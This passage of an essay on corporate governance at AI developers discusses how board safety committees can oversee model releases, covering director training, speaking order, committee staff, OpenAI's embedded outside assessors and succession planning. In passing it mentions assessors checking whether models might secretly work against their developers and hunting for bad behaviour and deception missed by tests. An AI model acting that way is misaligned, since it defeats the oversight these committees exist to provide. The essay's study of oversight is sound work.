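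Hepfer describes several kinds of cybersecurity training for directors. They can take a business-school course, or the whole board can hold a special session with an outside adviser, who interviews each director beforehand and checks afterwards what they learned. Some companies also hold learning forums every three or six months, where directors and managers discuss security without having to defend decisions.

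These suggestions come from Hepfer's work with boards, and Hepfer gives no figures on whether trained directors oversee security better. The chief executive chairs the forums and employees do most of the talking, so an AI developer's board could learn management's view of what a good safety test looks like. It would be better if the specialist and an outsider did some of the teaching.

A company could check whether the training works by giving each director an old safety report with a known flaw. If a director asks how many attempts the model was given, they have learned something useful. The chair shouldn't count directors who find nothing as technically literate, though they can still serve on the board.

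### Letting the specialist speak last

A chair can change the order of speaking at the next meeting, while training directors takes years. If the lay and literate directors question the head of safety before the specialist speaks, they can't take their cue from the specialist. In the version of the release decision where the specialist missed the flaw, the former finance minister would have had to voice that vague worry about how hard the researchers had tried, and the specialist might then have gone back to the appendix.

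This remedy for authority bias helps most when the specialist is wrong, but it could backfire when the specialist is right. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found that people who had already formed a preference gave too little weight to facts they learned later. If eight directors have each said they favour release, the specialist's remark about single attempts may come too late to change their minds.

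The chair can reduce that risk by asking for questions first and opinions only at the end. The specialist could also send colleagues the important facts before the meeting, including the page that mentions single attempts, without saying how to vote. That would give them what they need to think for themselves before they hear a verdict they could adopt instead.

The experiments on student groups support this change only indirectly, because the researchers didn't vary when an expert spoke. Still, the change takes almost no effort, and a board can easily reverse it. It would need some care at OpenAI, where Zico Kolter is both a specialist and the committee's chair, but another member could lead the questioning on releases.

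### People who work for the committee

Management can more easily isolate a specialist who has nobody else to turn to. When OpenAI set up its safety committee in 2024, Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards* reported that the company would consult two outside experts, the former government officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. They advised the company, not the committee. Later that year, after the committee became independent, OpenAI said its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases.

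A committee could instead hire a small staff, pay them from its own budget and have sole power to dismiss them. Two researchers could spend two weeks on a report that a part-time director has one weekend to read, and could rerun the biological-weapons test with a hundred attempts per task. They could also question the safety team between meetings, which could look like meddling if the specialist did it.

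American law requires listed companies to let their audit committees hire advisers and to pay for them. An AI developer could give its safety committee the same power, with a budget fixed in advance so that management can't cut it after a disagreement.

The special committee in the Emerging Communications case had its own adviser, but that didn't protect it, because the chief executive withheld the latest projections. The case suggests that staff who answer to a safety committee would also achieve little if management decided what they could see, though one case can't show how much a committee normally gains from having its own staff.

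### Hearing from people inside the company

Directors can get around filtered reports by talking to the people who did the work. Hepfer recommends that chairs and directors meet the security chief privately to learn what never reaches the board, for instance by asking which budget requests the company turned down.

At an AI developer, the head of safety may filter what the board hears, so these meetings should include the researchers who ran the tests. Even a lay director could ask them, "What would you have done with another month?" If they say they wanted to give the model more attempts, the board has learned about the flaw in the tests without a director having to find it in the appendix.

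This works only if staff feel safe. Korbak and colleagues say in their letter to OpenAI's committee that Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. So outsiders who examine a company also depend on insiders who are willing to explain things.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would place staff inside the company as assessors. Directors could hear from them as well as from management.

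| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are good enough |

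Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the terms of its pilot assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff will spend six weeks assessing a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will read records of past tests and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI is paying for the computing but not for the staff's work.

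OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report, which may not include results from internal-only models. But the Safety and Security Committee will get the complete findings. The directors should therefore learn more than the public does, and in a form that management hasn't edited.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at the company and can then take the dispute to executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, it can also approach the committee directly. That right would help a lone specialist if management was withholding information, because the assessors could warn the committee without being asked.

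The terms don't specify whether the directors will meet the assessors without management in the room. This matters because an assessor who hopes to return for the larger study planned for early 2027 may speak more freely if no executive is listening. A meeting would also let directors ask follow-up questions, which a written report doesn't allow. The committee could fix this by reserving half an hour for a private conversation. The other three may have agreed to terms different from Transluce's.

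### How much the assessors will see

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says it doesn't have that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

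OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That may well happen, but for now management has a good deal of control over what the assessors learn, and it also helped set their task. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles it wanted outside assessors to follow. Lowry and colleagues would see a risk of circular governance here, though METR will choose its own priorities within the agreed limits.

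The assessors aren't equally independent either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers and that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. The work may still make the models safer, but a committee should treat it as help for management and not as a check on management.

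The assessors have some protection against interference. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits in public as essential to the agreement. Its six evaluators will spend four months at OpenAI, and the company can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Embedding also lets outsiders examine models before anyone asks to release them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on finished models couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in making this argument, but the committee's veto over releases didn't cover that earlier stage either.

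The committee will still need people who can interpret the findings. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Five lay directors who received such evidence in full would probably ask management what it meant.

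### Preparing for the specialist to leave

Since a lone specialist may resign, fall ill or have to step aside, the committee should decide in advance who takes over. It could name a technically literate member as deputy, who would read the same papers, join the specialist's calls with the safety team and keep a list of unanswered questions. The deputy couldn't find every flaw the specialist would, but would know what worried the specialist and whom to ask.

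The committee could also keep an outside expert on call and refuse to vote on a release unless either the specialist or that expert has reviewed it. Management would then gain nothing by scheduling the vote for a week when the specialist is away. The expert must already have clearance to see confidential material, or the arrangement will fail when the committee needs it.

A company with two specialists should avoid losing both at once. If they join on the same day for three-year terms, they may also leave on the same day. Starting them 18 months apart gives the company time to replace one while the other is still there. Investors often dislike staggered terms for a whole board, which make it harder to vote out bad directors. But a company can stagger its specialists' planned departures even if every director stands for election each year.

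Planned departures also keep knowledge current. Spencer Stuart (2026), a recruitment firm, found that directors who left S&P 500 boards that year had served 11.3 years on average. Someone who stopped testing models 11 years ago would remember a very different technology. The case for deputies and staggered terms rests mostly on common sense, because the studies of expert directors didn't compare boards with and without such plans.

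### A hired adviser or another director?

If advisers can read reports, rerun tests and talk to staff, a company might question why it needs a specialist on the board. Advisers are easier to find than specialist directors because they can work for a rival's regulator one year and a developer the next, and they don't have to know anything about mergers or executive pay. A committee can also cover more subjects than any single director could by hiring a biologist for one release and a security expert for another, and it can replace either if the work is poor.

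But an adviser has no vote. If the committee ignores the advice, the adviser can complain or leave, while a director can vote no and ask the secretary to record the reasons. Delaware law also gives directors a right to inspect a company's records for purposes reasonably related to their job, whereas Transluce can only ask OpenAI for more access. And a director who stays for several years can remember, for example, that the safety team promised a better test, which an adviser who is there for six weeks may never hear about.

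Either a consultant or a director could prove more independent. A consultant who wants more work has a reason to please whoever signs the contract, so the committee should sign it. A director may have a similar motive if they want to keep their seat and fees. The auditors that developers agreed to hire under the White House accord will also be tempted to please management if management chooses and pays them.

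A more basic objection to relying on advisers is that lay directors who can't judge a safety report may be just as unable to judge the person they hire to read it. They would probably choose a famous name or a confident speaker, and the consultants in the cybersecurity study had seen boards wrongly reassured by charm. Southern Peru's directors trusted Goldman Sachs in much the same way.

Lay directors can partly protect themselves. They can give candidates the same old report they used to test themselves and see who finds its known flaw. They can also hire two advisers who tend to disagree and have each criticise the other's work in front of the board. But someone still has to notice when an adviser answers a slightly different question from the one the board asked.

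Advisers are more useful to a board that already has a specialist, who can suggest candidates, explain what each is good at and check each adviser's first report. The committee could let a technically literate member choose at least one adviser from outside the specialist's circle, so that the advisers don't all share the specialist's blind spots.
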